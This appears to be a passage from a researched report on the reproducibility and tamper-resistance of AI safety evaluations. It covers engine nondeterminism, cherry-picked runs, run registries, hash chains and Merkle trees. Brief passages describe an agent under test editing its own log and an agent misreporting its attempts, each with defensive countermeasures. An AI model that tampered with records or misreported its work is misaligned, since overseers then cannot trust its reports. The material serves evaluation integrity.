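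Their figures also show that repeated runs on one engine can miss the engine's effect entirely. On GSM8K, the distilled model's score did not vary across twelve seeds on either engine, yet the two engines' scores differed by 16.6 points. A tester who used only Ollama would have reported a stable but misleading result. The 8.9-point difference in jailbreak success rate between engines came from the same distilled model, so it is unclear to what extent larger models would show a similar difference.

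### What identical outputs cost

Engineers can remove the effect of the batch by making the software add each request's numbers in the same order whatever else the server is doing. With such software, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. The software was slower, though. A test of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds with the default settings of the vLLM engine, 55 seconds with the first batch-independent version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

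Later systems have reduced the cost, according to their own developers.

| Measurement | Cost of batch-independent output |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 requests | 1.6 to 2.1 times the normal time |
| Built-in deterministic modes of two engines, in Detent's tests | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per output token |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per output token |

Xin and colleagues kept the fast routines and fixed only the few values through which the batch affects which routine is chosen. They measured the largest slowdowns for the built-in modes on overloaded servers with growing queues. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to vLLM's response time, while vLLM's own batch-independent routines more than doubled the response time.

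Commercial providers have a stronger reason to avoid these modes than safety testers do. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which a server was handling eleven requests, one of which needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower routines, and throughput fell by 56%. For a laboratory that runs a few hundred prompts on its own GPUs, doubling the run time matters little.

Batch-independent software can also repeat sampled text. Xin and colleagues replayed 512 answers at temperature 1 with fixed seeds, in different batches, and all of them matched exactly. An exact match is guaranteed only if the model, engine, hardware set-up and internal settings stay the same. Replaying an answer also adds no information about the model's usual behaviour. If a model answers a request dangerously in one attempt out of five, replaying a single refusal a hundred times will not reveal this. Exact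 replay can, however, show that a laboratory did obtain a surprising output.

### Forty-two comparisons with HELM

Batzner and colleagues reported the faults described earlier in HELM's shop-listing test and in Pythia's empty outputs as part of a larger study. They ran three models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B, on fourteen HELM benchmarks, with one question and one response per item. They compared the score for each of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark with the official record.

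For every item they could match by content hash, the researchers compared the scores on the benchmark's main metrics and counted a pair as agreeing if the scores differed by no more than 0.000000001. This test compares only scores, so two wrong answers count as agreeing even if they share no words.

Matching succeeded for 39 combinations and failed for the other three, which were the three models on Entity-Matching, the shop-listing test in which the row order had changed. The recipe used a fixed seed and both records had the same 1,000 item identifiers, but none of the prompts matched. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by rebuilding the software environments. The environment with version 2.0.3 of the data library pandas selected the official items, and the one with version 2.3.3 selected the local items. Storing the seed and recipe therefore doesn't guarantee the same items, so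 the items themselves need to be stored too.

The largest disagreement among the matched combinations was Pythia's on SyntheticReasoning-Natural, a test of reasoning from facts and rules. The recipe sets the temperature to 0, so sampling cannot explain it. In the official run, every answer Pythia generated began with a line break. The recipe treats a line break as the end of the answer, so the software deleted everything after it and the scorer gave zero. Someone who saw only the average score would probably conclude that Pythia could not do the task. The surviving files indicate that the official run used the hosting company Together.ai, while the local run used the transformers library.

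On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, agreement was 92.2% for Pythia, 92.0% for Vicuna and 92.7% for Falcon. The recipe asks for five answers at temperature 1.0, so two correct executions should differ on some items. If an item has probability p of scoring 1 in each run, two independent runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The first term is the chance that both runs score 1, and the second is the chance that both score 0. The runs almost always agree on items that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, but they agree only half the time on an item with p = 0.5.

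The official record complicates this explanation because it holds only one answer per item, although the recipe asks for five. The study therefore compared one attempt with five. Batzner and colleagues regard the 92% as consistent with random sampling but do not rule out a small change in the serving software. A second local run, compared with the first, would have shown how much variation sampling alone produces.

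Several other combinations also did not fully agree. The researchers checked some of them by hand and found that most answers matched and that the real changes were mostly in Pythia. They could not tell whether the cause was the model file, its compression, the number format, the tokenizer or the GPU routines, because the old records lacked the necessary details.

A high agreement percentage can also mean little when one outcome is rare. Suppose two runs each mark 2% of a model's responses as unsafe, with no item marked unsafe in both. The runs still agree on 96% of items, because both mark those items as safe.

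### The error of a repeated score

Averages are steadier than verdicts on single items, and a tester can calculate how much steadier. Suppose a benchmark has n items and the model answers each one K times. The standard error (SE), which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is given by

SE² = (B + W / K) / n.

B is the between-item variance, which measures how much the items differ in their probability of an unsafe response. W is the within-item variance, which measures how much repeated verdicts on the same item differ. It is the average of p(1 − p) over all items, where p is an item's probability of an unsafe response. The formula treats the items as an independent sample of the requests the tester cares about.

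If a model never answers 100 of 200 prompts unsafely and answers each of the other 100 unsafely 20% of the time, its mean unsafe rate is 10%. The probabilities, 0 and 0.2, are each 0.1 away from the mean, so the between-item variance is B = 0.1² = 0.01. The within-item variance is 0 for the first 100 prompts and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the others, so its mean is W = 0.08.

If a tester reruns the same 200 prompts once each, the rate varies only because of within-item variance, with a standard deviation of √(0.08 / 200) = 0.02, or 2.0 points. The full standard error, which also accounts for how another 200 prompts might be easier or harder, is √(0.09 / 200), or 2.1 points.

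| Repeats per prompt (K) | Standard deviation between reruns | Full standard error | 95% range for the difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 2.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 1.1 points | ±2.5 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 0.95 points | ±1.8 points |
| No limit | 0 | 0.7 points | 0 |

More repeats make reruns agree better, but the full standard error never falls below 0.7 points because the prompts stay the same. A tester collecting 2,000 responses would get a smaller error, 0.67 points, by using 2,000 different prompts of the same kind. But good prompts are often scarce, and B and W can't be separated with only one response per prompt. In the example, B and W add up to 0.09 at K = 1, and the data would look the same if every prompt had a 10% chance of an unsafe response.

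With several repeats of each prompt, the tester can calculate the full standard error from the item-level data alone by averaging the scores for each prompt, dividing the variance of these averages by the number of prompts, n, and taking the square root. The result includes variation both between prompts and between repeats of the same prompt. If the judge scores every new response, the within-item variance also includes the judge's inconsistency.

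Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators with enough resources sample at a temperature above 0, run the test several times and report the mean with error bars. They recommend FP32 for those who make a single run at temperature 0. Repeated sampling seems better for safety testing, because users usually interact with a model that has sampling switched on, and a single response per item cannot show how often a refusal fails. Error bars from repeated runs don't include constant differences between engines, so Pape and colleagues advise reporting those differences separately.

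### Reproducing a score from a closed model

A tester who uses a closed model cannot control the batch, the engine or the hardware, so "reproduced" should mean that the second run's rate agrees with the first within an error the testers have stated, not that the text is identical. In the example, rates of 10% and 14% would agree at K = 1, because the 4-point difference is less than 5.5 points. At K = 10, the same difference would need an explanation.

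Under this standard, testers could "reproduce" a result by using few prompts, because a small test is too noisy to reveal any but large differences. They should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and collect enough responses to detect it. If a regulator cares about a change of 3 points, one response to each of 200 prompts is not enough.

Expecting the same prompts to produce unsafe responses in both runs would be a mistake. In the example, each run produces about 20 unsafe responses. A prompt that led to one in the first run has only a 20% chance of doing so in the second, so about four of the 20 would recur. A developer might cite the other 16 as proof that the first test was faulty, even though the model had not changed.

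Sometimes the model itself has changed, because a provider can alter the weights, number format, safety filters or serving software without changing the version name. Pape and colleagues advise testers to repeat important evaluations of hosted models and to treat the results as valid for the date of the run. Their experiments cover only engines that users run themselves, so they do not show how often or how much hosted models change. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites a method that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version.

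Testers can apply the same idea to safety scores by repeating a fixed set of prompts soon after the main run, to measure the normal variation, and again some months later. A later difference well beyond the normal variation indicates that something changed, but testers can't tell from it whether the change was in the model or in the software around it. This method will miss small changes. With the 200 prompts of the example and K = 1, it would usually miss a drift of 2 points.

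If the provider exposes only a version name, the manifest cannot identify the model, and the rest of the record has to supply some of the missing information. Much of the following list comes from Pape and colleagues' recommendations.

- The provider, the model name in the request and the name in each response.
- The date and time of each request.
- Every parameter in the request, with "not sent" for those left to the provider.
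- Any system fingerprint, a code that some providers return to identify the current software configuration.
- Retries, fallback models and, if a routing service chose between several hosts, the host that answered.
- Every response and verdict from every repeat, since reporting only the best run would hide the variation.
- The results of the fixed prompt set, with the dates of its repetitions.

A changed fingerprint is good evidence that the configuration changed, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence that the configuration stayed the same, because only the provider knows which changes alter the fingerprint.

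## Keeping every run, including failed and corrected ones

A tester who repeats a run gets several scores for the same model and could publish only the most flattering one. An append-only archive makes this much harder to hide, because testers may add records but nobody may alter or delete them. The rule covers pilots, retries, crashed or cancelled runs, and runs whose judge later proved faulty.

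People usually decide whether to delete these runs after seeing the result. Each deletion can be justified on its own, since a pilot used only a few items, a crashed run has no final score, and a faulty judge's verdicts are wrong. But suppose a bug hides the second half of each response from the judge. A developer who gets a surprisingly high unsafe-response rate will look for a fault, find the bug and delete the run. If the rate is low, probably nobody will look. The rates that remain on record will therefore be too low on average.

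A run can be kept on record without being counted in the main results. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which describes a system for improving the tests of tool-using agents, keeps its development and diagnostic runs, including some from before a scoring fix, but leaves them out of its main results. It also separates infrastructure failures from task failures. Safety testers need the same distinction, because a server failure could otherwise be mistaken for a refusal. *Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026), which describes a system for agents whose personas adapt to the situation and change over time, keeps the original record of every failed or superseded result, together with the reason for replacing it.

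### The life of a record

The tester should register a run before it starts by giving it an identifier and writing down the planned settings, the number of items and the purpose, such as pilot or main run. The harness then adds an entry to this record when the run starts and another when it finishes, fails or is cancelled. Scoring gets its own entry, because testers may score the outputs later or more than once. If somebody finds an error, they can supersede the record with a corrected one or retract it, which means declaring it unfit for use without replacing it.

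The following invented registry covers four runs of one safety test.

| No. | Run | Event | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | registered | pilot, 20 items |
| 2 | A | started | |
| 3 | A | finished | |
| 4 | B | registered | main run, 200 items |
| 5 | B | started | |
| 6 | B | failed | provider outage after 120 items |
| 7 | C | registered | retry of B |
| 8 | C | started | |
| 9 | C | finished | 120 outputs reused from B |
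| 10 | C | scored | 9.5% unsafe |
| 11 | D | registered | second main run, 200 items |
| 12 | D | started | |
| 13 | C | scored again | 12.0% unsafe; supersedes entry 10, in which the judge saw only half of each response |

The registry still contains the wrong score of 9.5%, so anyone who has already quoted it can find out what happened to it. The registry also shows that run D started but has no recorded end, so a reader can ask whether the tester lost it in a crash or left it out because they disliked its score.

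The `status` field of an Inspect log covers the middle of this life cycle. If the process stops suddenly, the status stays at "started". UK AISI provides a recovery function that combines the items already in the log with those still in a temporary database. By default, it writes the result to a new file beside the crashed log, but it can optionally replace that log.

A run can have the status "success" even if some items did not finish. A tester who recovers the log of a crashed run can treat the items that were in progress as terminated by the operator. If no other items are outstanding, the recovered log gets the status "success" and Inspect will not run those items again. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a run also always ends as "success" if the tester sets Inspect to score items that hit an error and never to fail the run because of errors. Analysts should therefore count the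 items with errors as well as check the status.

Other projects use final states that give more detail about why a run ended. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026), in which a language model proposes changes to machine-learning code and tests them, gives each trial a final state of kept, discarded or "failed_invalid". A discarded trial ran properly but its change was not adopted, while an invalid one broke a rule or crashed, and its record includes the type of failure. The released ledger refers to each trial's raw log but the release omits those logs, so readers can count the invalid trials but cannot check whether a particular trial was labelled correctly.

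### Why registration comes first

If testers record a run only when it is complete, an abandoned run leaves no record. An archive of five runs then looks the same whether testers started only those five or kept the best five out of twenty. If testers register each run before anyone knows the result, a reader can compare the planned runs with the completed ones.

Registry entries also need consecutive numbers, so that removing one leaves a visible gap. The random identifiers that suit run records would not reveal the removal. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out research, uses a recorder that numbers each event, including the start and completion of every attempt. The system under test reports the events, but software outside its workspace adds the times, so the system cannot misstate how long an attempt took. After the run, the evaluators also check the system's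 files for attempts it never reported.

A registry shows what testers meant to run, which may differ from what ran. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), the log of one batch listed 48 runs as completed within a minute, when none had run. The header of another log listed a local model server, although the runs had gone to a hosted service. The researchers found both errors because the program under test kept its own ledger of events, and they took all their results from that ledger. Without a record of events, a registry of the runs would not have shown that the 48 entries were empty.

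Registration cannot stop someone from running a test secretly on another computer and registering only the settings that did well. Registration works better if the harness will not start without a registry entry, or if an outside body holds the registry. For a hosted model, an auditor can also compare the registered runs with the provider's bill, which shows how many tokens the tester bought. A developer testing its own model on its own machines has no such bill, so outsiders have to trust the developer or insist on supervising the tests.

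### How much selection can change a score

The harm from reporting only the best run is easy to calculate for the 200-prompt example, in which the true mean unsafe-response rate is 10% and reruns vary with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. If a developer makes N independent runs and publishes the lowest rate, that rate will on average be about

10% − d × 2.0 points,

where d is the expected value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For five runs, d is 1.16, so the published rate is about 7.7%. For ten runs, d is 1.54 and the rate about 6.9%.

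| Runs made | d | Average of the lowest rate | Chance that the lowest is 7% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.0% | 8% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 8.9% | 15% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7.7% | 34% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.9% | 57% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 6.3% | 81% |

The formula is an approximation because it assumes that each run's rate follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true of sums of many independent outcomes. The exact distribution in this example is binomial, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. For the lowest of ten runs, the exact average is 7.0%, while the formula gives 6.9%. For five runs, the two methods agree to one decimal place. The last column uses the exact distribution.

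If a regulator required a rate of 7% or less, this model should fail, and a single run would pass it only 8% of the time. A developer who made ten runs would have a better than even chance of getting at least one passing score. The passing run's manifest would be complete and its outputs genuine, so inspecting that record alone could not reveal the other nine. A developer who hides those nine runs also discards the best available estimate, the average of all ten, which would be close to 10% with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

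The differences in the table come from chance alone, but selection can distort the reported rate more when the settings also vary between runs. A developer who tried all twelve of Zhang's judge prompts on DeepSeek V3 and recorded only the result from the most lenient one would have lowered the reported rate far more than by repeating one run and keeping the lowest result.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

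The best-documented dispute about hidden runs concerns Chatbot Arena, a public site that tests the general quality of models. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

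"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some providers had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Records of removed models were also incomplete. Chatbot Arena's operators had officially listed 47 models as retired, but by the researchers' count they had silently removed 205 of the 243 public models.

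Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they believed the site was showing Cohere's models too rarely. They disclose this, and that Cohere submitted its own private variants to measure the effect. They first recommend that the leaderboard's operators permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. They also propose a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time.

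Arena's operators reply that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit variants. They also dispute the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated by simulation that testing ten variants gains a provider about 100 points. Arena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimates the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by 11 points wins about 52% of contests, and one that leads by 100 points wins about 64%.

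The formula for the best of N runs helps explain the gap. A gain of 100 points from ten variants implies a standard deviation of about 65 points between variants, while a gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies about 5 points. Random variation in the votes could plausibly produce the smaller spread. A spread of 65 points would mostly reflect real differences between the variants, in which case the provider has picked a better model and much of its higher rating is deserved. Arena also makes this point and adds that new votes after the release gradually remove the part of the rating that is due to luck.

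That is a fair defence of the published rating, but it doesn't justify hiding the others. The blogger Simon Willison complained that the operators' first replies skipped the issue he found most interesting, which was that vendors could submit dozens of models and withdraw all but the best without publishing the withdrawn models' scores. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell how much of the winner's lead was luck. If a provider tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena has since made plans to mark the rating as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. A safety score in a release document has no equivalent correction, because nobody adds new responses to it after publication.

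### Retries and mixed results

Failed runs are common enough that Inspect has a command for retrying them. According to UK AISI, the command leaves the failed log unchanged and writes a new one with the same `task_id`. Inspect copies the finished items from the old log and runs only the rest. This saves money, but the new log can contain outputs generated at different times.

Suppose a run stops on Friday after 120 of 200 items and the tester resumes it on Monday. Over the weekend, the provider loosens a safety filter. If 10% of Friday's responses and 20% of Monday's were unsafe, the combined result would be 28 unsafe responses out of 200, or 14%, a rate that neither version of the service had. Inspect stores a start time for each item, so an analyst can split the results by day. But the split would not be a clean comparison, because long agent tasks are more likely to be unfinished when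 a run stops.

The code can also change between attempts. UK AISI's reference page *inspect eval-retry* explains that a retry runs the code named in the old log with the settings recorded there. If the tester has since edited a task file named in the log, the retry will presumably run the edited version. A tester who has fixed a bug should therefore start a new run instead of retrying, and leave the old items out.

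UK AISI's *Eval Sets* describes an Inspect command that runs many tests together and retries failures up to ten times. By default, once a task succeeds, the command deletes the logs of its failed attempts. The remaining log may not show that there were earlier failures, even if there were nine. The option `--no-retry-cleanup` keeps the failed logs, and anyone building an archive should turn it on before the first run.

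LangChain, a company that makes tools for building software with language models, describes a method that keeps even less of the record. Users following its guide don't log runs that ended in an error, then rerun those examples and add the results to the same experiment. This is convenient for a developer fixing a chatbot, but it removes the evidence a safety archive needs to show that anything went wrong.

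Retrying single items can also bias a score if they failed for a reason related to safety. UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* lists one Inspect option that treats a provider's refusal to answer as an error and another that retries items after errors. If a provider's filter blocks a request half the time and the model answers dangerously whenever the request gets through, a single attempt has a 50% chance of giving an unsafe response. With both options on and three retries allowed, that chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. Inspect scores only the final attempt but keeps a list of the errors it retried, so an analyst can find the affected items.

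The opposite mistake is to count a copy as a new run. *Emergi-PersonaOS* gives each model request a fingerprint and may reuse an earlier response when the fingerprints match. Inspect can also store responses for reuse. A tester who repeats a run with caching on may get identical outputs and conclude that the model is perfectly consistent. Testers should record which outputs came from a cache and which run first produced them.

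### Two ways to correct a record

Errors that somebody finds after a run has finished are harder to handle, because the record is complete and others may already have cited it. Batzner and colleagues treat each accepted record in their store as immutable and propose three ways of marking a problem:

- To correct a record, a contributor adds a new one. The old record stays and gets a `superseded_by` field with the new identifier, and a `preceded_by` field points back to it.
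- To retract a record, a maintainer marks it as retracted and gives a short reason.
- If people disagree about a record and its metadata cannot settle the matter, a maintainer marks it as disputed.

Batzner and colleagues illustrate the last of these with an invented case. An agent's developers complain that a leaderboard tested it with an outdated harness, while another contributor wants to keep the score as the public record of the time. The maintainers keep the record, link it to the discussion and invite the developers to submit a second record made with the current harness. They do not decide which score is right. The paper presents the procedure as a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed a record in the store.

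Inspect instead lets a tester change a score within the log. The editing function keeps the original value as the first entry in the score's history, adds the new value with the author, the time and an optional reason, and recalculates the averages. Another function marks individual items as invalid, also recording the author and time, and a batch run will then automatically retry the log. Editing scores is convenient when a person has read twenty responses and disagrees with the judge on three of them, because the log contains both the judge's verdicts and the corrections.

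| | Batzner and colleagues' store | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Where the correction goes | A new record | The score history in the same log |
| Where the old score stays | In the old record | At the start of the history |
| What changes in the old file | A flag or a pointer | Scores, averages and history |
| What could erase the old score | Deleting the record | Overwriting the file without the history |

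The history in an Inspect log is append-only as long as everyone uses the editing functions, but the log file itself can be overwritten. The function that saves a log writes to the log's original location by default, and anyone with permission to write there can save a version with no history. UK AISI warns that the contents of Hugging Face's buckets, one of the storage services it supports, can change, and it advises users to give each shared run its own path so that nobody overwrites an earlier log.

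Inspect does offer a partial safeguard for logs stored on Amazon S3. It can block a save if the file has changed since the editor opened it. This stops colleagues from accidentally erasing each other's corrections, but not from deliberately replacing the file.

The store's proposal is closer to an append-only archive but is not strictly one, because adding `superseded_by` to an old record changes that record and its hash. A researcher who had cited the old hash in a paper would find that the file no longer matched, and would have to check whether the scores had changed too. Contributions go through Git, which keeps earlier versions, so the original record should still be recoverable.

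A strict archive would never change an existing file. It would put the pointer only in the new record, and retractions and disputes would be separate records that point to the one they concern. Someone who has only the old file cannot see that it has been replaced, so the archive needs an index that readers check before using a record. Software can rebuild this index from the pointers at any time. If two people independently correct the same record, the index should list both corrections as unresolved, because automatically picking the newer one would always favor the last editor.

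Inspect users can get the same result by leaving the original log untouched, saving each edited version under a new name, and noting in its metadata which log it supersedes and why. File permissions can enforce this among honest colleagues, but proving to an outsider that nobody altered the files takes cryptographic methods.

### Storage costs and buried readers

Keeping every run is probably affordable for tests with single questions and answers, judging by the figures behind Batzner and colleagues' cost estimate. They assume 1,000 items per evaluation and about 192,000 tokens including the judge's, which at roughly four characters per token is less than one megabyte of text. Generating that text with a mid-priced model would cost about $0.96. The text of all 230,000 evaluations in the estimate would take up about 177 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk, and would cost about $221,000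 to generate again.

Agent runs are much larger, partly because of how harnesses record them. Each time an agent takes a turn, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds one message and the log stores each request in full, a task with N turns stores 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1)/2 messages. A task with 100 turns would store 5,050 messages, of which only 100 are different.

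Newer versions of Inspect store each repeated message once and compress the result. UK AISI reports that this typically makes agent benchmark logs ten times smaller, with larger reductions for longer tasks. Inspect's default format was already about an eighth of the size of the plain-text alternative. Neither saving loses any information. Inspect can also leave the items out of the log, but this makes re-analysis impossible, so it is a poor way to save disk space.

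Leaving out details that seem unimportant can also delay a diagnosis. In the study of the database agent, the ledger recorded that the model's request lacked a required field but, by design, did not include what the model had written. For ten days of measurements, the researchers could see that the field was missing but not where the model had put the information instead. They eventually added a temporary option to save the full requests.

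Testers can keep every run, including pilots and crashes, without overwhelming readers if they declare a primary run, the one whose score they will report as the main result. They have to name it when they register it, because a primary run chosen afterwards could be the one with the best score. They should also decide in advance what happens if it crashes. A workable rule is to replace it with the first complete run that uses the registered settings.

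Extra runs can then appear beside the primary one without changing it. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes an auditing system for agents that use tools, and a planned comparison with three fixed random seeds. If the researchers add a fourth seed, they report it as an additional run and do not merge it into the original set. Their software also blocks averaging across runs that differ in the model, prompt, tools, data or task identifiers, and lists the fields that differ. Without this check, someone could quietly dilute a bad result by averaging it with easier runs.

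Verma recommends that every published table or figure cite the identifier of the run behind it. Readers can then ignore the rest of the archive if they want only the main score, or go straight to the run's record if they doubt it. In Inspect, an analyst can list logs by status and read only their headers, so keeping many failed runs need not slow down the search for a successful one.

The published report needs only one more sentence to account for the other runs. For example, it could give the primary run's rate as 10.5% and add that four more complete runs with the same settings gave rates between 8.0% and 12.5%, that two runs crashed, and that all seven runs are in the archive.

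## Protecting the archive: tampering, dangerous content and retention

A developer's promise that all seven runs are in the archive means little if the developer can replace a file without anyone noticing. The edit history in an Inspect log cannot prevent this, because it is stored in the same file as the data, and the author's name in it is whatever text the editor types.

A digital signature would at least confirm who signed a record. The signer computes it from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. But the key's owner can still sign a different version later, and in safety testing the owner is often the developer of the tested model. Outsiders therefore need a way to detect that an old record has changed, whoever changed it.

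### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to all the earlier ones. The log starts with a fixed value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. When record number i arrives, the software joins it to the previous hash and hashes the two together:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, H is the hash function and ‖ means concatenation. The newest hash, called the head, therefore depends on every record so far and on their order.

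In the invented registry of four runs, entry 10 gives the first score of run C as 9.5%. Suppose the tester changes that score to 8.5% after making entry 13. This changes h_10, and also h_11, h_12 and h_13, because the software computes each hash from the one before. An auditor who had copied the old h_13 would recompute the chain and get a different value. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries would have the same effect.

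The tester could recompute those four hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered registry would then be consistent with itself. A chain is therefore useful only if somebody outside the tester's control holds an earlier head. A SHA-256 head is 32 bytes long, so the tester can send it to an auditor every evening or print it in a paper. The tester can then secretly alter only the records added since the last head was shared.

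Chains are slow to check when the log is long. To confirm that one early record belongs to a log of a million, an auditor has to work through nearly all the later ones.

### Merkle trees

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle devised a faster structure in the 1970s. The software hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For eight records, whose own hashes are x1 to x8, the tree looks like this:

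```
root = H(A, B)
A = H(C, D)                  B = H(E, F)
C = H(x1, x2)  D = H(x3, x4)   E = H(x5, x6)  F = H(x7, x8)
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the tester gives the auditor the record and the hashes x4, C and B. The auditor hashes the record to get x3, combines it with x4 to get D, combines C with D to get A, and combines A with B. If the result equals the root that the auditor already holds, the record is in the log.

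Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. Since 2^20 is 1,048,576, a proof for a record in a log of a million needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root H(A, E) when the log had six records, and the log now has eight. The tester supplies A, E and F. The auditor checks that H(A, E) equals the old root and that H(A, H(E, F)) equals the new one. If the tester had changed any of the first six records, nobody could practically find three values that pass both checks.

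Certificate Transparency has used such logs on a large scale for more than a decade. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate from one of many companies that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011, attackers broke into one of these companies, DigiNotar in the Netherlands, and issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains. Engineers at Google then designed public Merkle logs for certificates and published the specification in 2013. A company that issues a certificate submits it to a log and gets back a signed timestamp, in which the log operator promises to add the certificate within a fixed time, typically 24 hours. Chrome rejects new certificates that lack these timestamps. In 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without Google's permission.

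The log let Google discover Symantec's mistake, though it did not prevent it. The system works because browsers force companies to use the logs and website owners have a reason to search them for certificates in their own name. A regulator could meet the first condition for AI evaluations by ignoring any score without an inclusion proof. The second is harder to meet, because an outsider who finds one run in the log cannot tell whether others are missing.

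### What the proofs leave open

Chains and trees cannot show that a record was true when somebody wrote it. In the study of the database agent, for instance, a hash chain would have preserved the false list of 48 completed runs. Chains and trees also cannot reveal a run that nobody entered, which is why registering runs before launch matters.

Comparing the provider's bill with the token counts Inspect stores for each registered run can reveal some of the missing runs. If five registered runs used 400,000 tokens each and the bill is for 4 million, then 2 million tokens are unexplained, enough for five more runs. Programmers also use tokens to debug their code, so the comparison works best if the laboratory uses a separate account for evaluations and registers its debugging too.

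A dishonest operator could also keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for the public, each with valid proofs. Outside witnesses make this risky for the operator. A witness is an organisation that stores the newest root, requires a consistency proof before it accepts the next one, and signs each root it accepts. Readers rely only on roots that several witnesses have signed. A dated signature proves that the records under that root existed by that date, although they may be much older.

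Hashes reveal a deletion but cannot restore the deleted record, whereas write-once storage prevents the deletion. UK AISI recommends Amazon's S3 service as a more permanent and secure place for logs than a local disk, but by default an authorised user can still delete files from it. With S3's Object Lock in compliance mode, nobody, including the account owner, can delete or overwrite a stored version before its retention date. The weaker governance mode lets users with a special permission do so.

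In tests of agents, an agent that can run commands may also be able to edit its own log. The log writer should therefore run on a separate machine for which the agent has no password, and it should record each model request and tool result as it passes through. If the log instead relies on the agent's own reports, a Merkle tree can reveal later changes to those reports but not whether they were accurate.

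Changing the key after every entry can limit the damage if an agent reaches the log writer anyway. The writer and the auditor start with the same secret key, K_1. The writer uses it to compute an authentication code for the first entry, replaces it with K_2 = H(K_1), where H is a hash function, and erases K_1. It repeats this for every entry. An agent that takes over at entry 500 finds only K_500. It cannot feasibly reverse the hash to recover earlier keys, so it cannot forge codes for the first 499 entries. The auditor, who kept K_1, can compute every key and check every code. The agent could still delete entries from the end of the log, so the writer should regularly send the auditor the current number of entries.

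Some processors can also attest to the software they run. The chip hashes the program loaded into a protected area of memory, then signs that hash and the program's output with a key built in by the manufacturer. If the program is a harness that also hashes the model's weights, an outsider can check, without seeing the weights, that this harness produced this score from them. This attestation is much stronger evidence than a log the developer wrote, but it depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer. An attested harness may still contain a poor judge prompt, and the developer can hide an attested run that went badly.

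### Transcripts that nobody should simply publish

Outsiders could check the most if the laboratory published everything, but safety transcripts often contain material that could do harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with the US government's centre for AI testing, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Scale tested about 30 models and found that they answered most questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. An archive with one answer from each model to each question would hold about 18,000 responses, including some that could help people cause harm.

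Transcripts of government tests may contain more dangerous material than a member of the public could obtain. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed.

Even harmless test items can need protection, because a model trained on them may do well without having the skill they test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST service that tests models on datasets it keeps private for this reason. Transcripts need the same protection if they contain the test questions. Personal data also needs protection when testers take prompts from real conversations or let an agent work in a real mailbox.

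Laboratories have four main choices, which they can combine.

| Choice | What an outsider can check | What the outsider has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Every score, by reading or rescoring the outputs | That no runs are missing and the outputs are genuine |
| Hashes only | Whether a text shown later matches the one recorded | All the scores, until somebody shows the texts |
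| Redaction | The averages and the scores of the visible items | The scores of the hidden items |
| Access for vetted analysts | The public can read the analysts' findings; the analysts can rescore everything | For the public, the analysts' competence and independence |

If a laboratory redacts the responses that a judge marked as unsafe, readers can discover that the published unsafe rate is too low, but not that it is too high. Suppose the judge marked 20 of 200 responses as unsafe, and the laboratory redacted those 20. Readers can check the other 180 for dangerous answers that the judge missed, but they cannot check whether any of the 20 were harmless. The laboratory can reduce this problem by hiding only the dangerous passages, and by hashing each message separately so that a vetted analyst can confirm that the full version matches the redacted one.

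Restricting access to vetted analysts preserves the most evidence for the least exposure, and it seems the best choice for hazardous chemistry or biology. But somebody has to select the analysts, and a developer who selects them can choose friendly ones. Software may eventually make some of this access unnecessary. According to Edwards, the NIST centre began working with the non-profit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential.

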